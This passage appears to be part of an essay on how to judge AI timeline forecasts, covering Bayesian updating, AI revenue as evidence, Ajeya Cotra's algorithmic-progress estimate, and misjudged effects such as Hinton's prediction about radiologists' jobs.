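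If both views predict the same scores, the scores can't help anyone choose between them. Suppose a reader gives each view a 50% chance of being right, and both imply an 80% chance that AI reaches some score by the end of 2026. If AI reaches that score, the reader should still give each view 50%. A result would help if one view made it more likely than the other did. For example, if the early view implied a 60% chance of revenue reaching a certain level and the late view only 20%, reaching that level should raise the reader's probability for the early view to 75%.

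Revenue may be the best such test so far, because Erdil accepts it as relevant. In a 2025 statement that Taylor collected, he said it was plausible that all remote work would be automated within ten years, since that would follow if AI revenue kept growing as it had. He put the chance at only about 30% because he expected growth to slow. Revenue has instead beaten the forecasts of nearly every group. Anyone who reasons as Erdil did should therefore consider such automation somewhat more likely, though customers can pay a great deal for tools that help workers without replacing them.

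The available data don't show that the people who forecast most accurately in the short run also have the best long-run views. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected AI to outdo all human workers by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Among participants in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy and estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Those estimates are as long-range as AGI forecasts, though they don't predict when AGI will arrive.

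For the same reason, the panels' misses don't automatically bring forward their dates for AGI, which still centre on the late 2040s. Suppose a panelist thought that AGI was ten doublings of the time horizon away and expected one doubling a year. If doublings actually take four months, her wait shrinks from ten years to a little over three. But if her date depends on how long researchers will need to make AI learn on the job, faster doublings needn't change it. Readers could tell much more easily which forecasts the news of 2026 has undermined if panels published the reasons for their dates.

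A forecast can also miss the date when most of its inputs are right. A comment under Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading quotes Scott Alexander's later review of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast. She came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would get, but she assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold gain and the second a 243-fold one, so the error made her date too late. Her estimate had relied mainly on one study of a fairly easy image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the improvements.

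Forecasters have also tended to predict AI's effects less accurately than its abilities, often overestimating the effects and underestimating the abilities. In his 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did so in 2022. But the wave of AI-generated propaganda he predicted didn't arrive, as Astral Codex Ten notes. Sam Altman said in 2026 that he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs AI would have eliminated by then, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks that people who predicted fast improvement have clearly been right, and he finds the lack of disruption more puzzling as a result.

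Hinton was roughly right about AI's ability to read scans, and regulators have approved about a hundred systems for it, but he was wrong about the effect on radiologists' jobs. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he says that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, so demand for radiologists didn't fall. He had also based his view of the whole profession on one former student who only read scans and never talked to patients.

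His mistake matters less for the prediction of a superhuman AI researcher than for the later chapters of AI 2027, because the company that builds such a researcher would be the first to use it. In another prediction that Taylor collected, Matthew Barnett expects that the scenario will "look ~correct based on vibes until around 2029" and that the American economy won't grow by more than 15% in any year up to then. In his view, even a perfect score on the scenario's predictions for 2026 would be no reason to expect the rest to come true.
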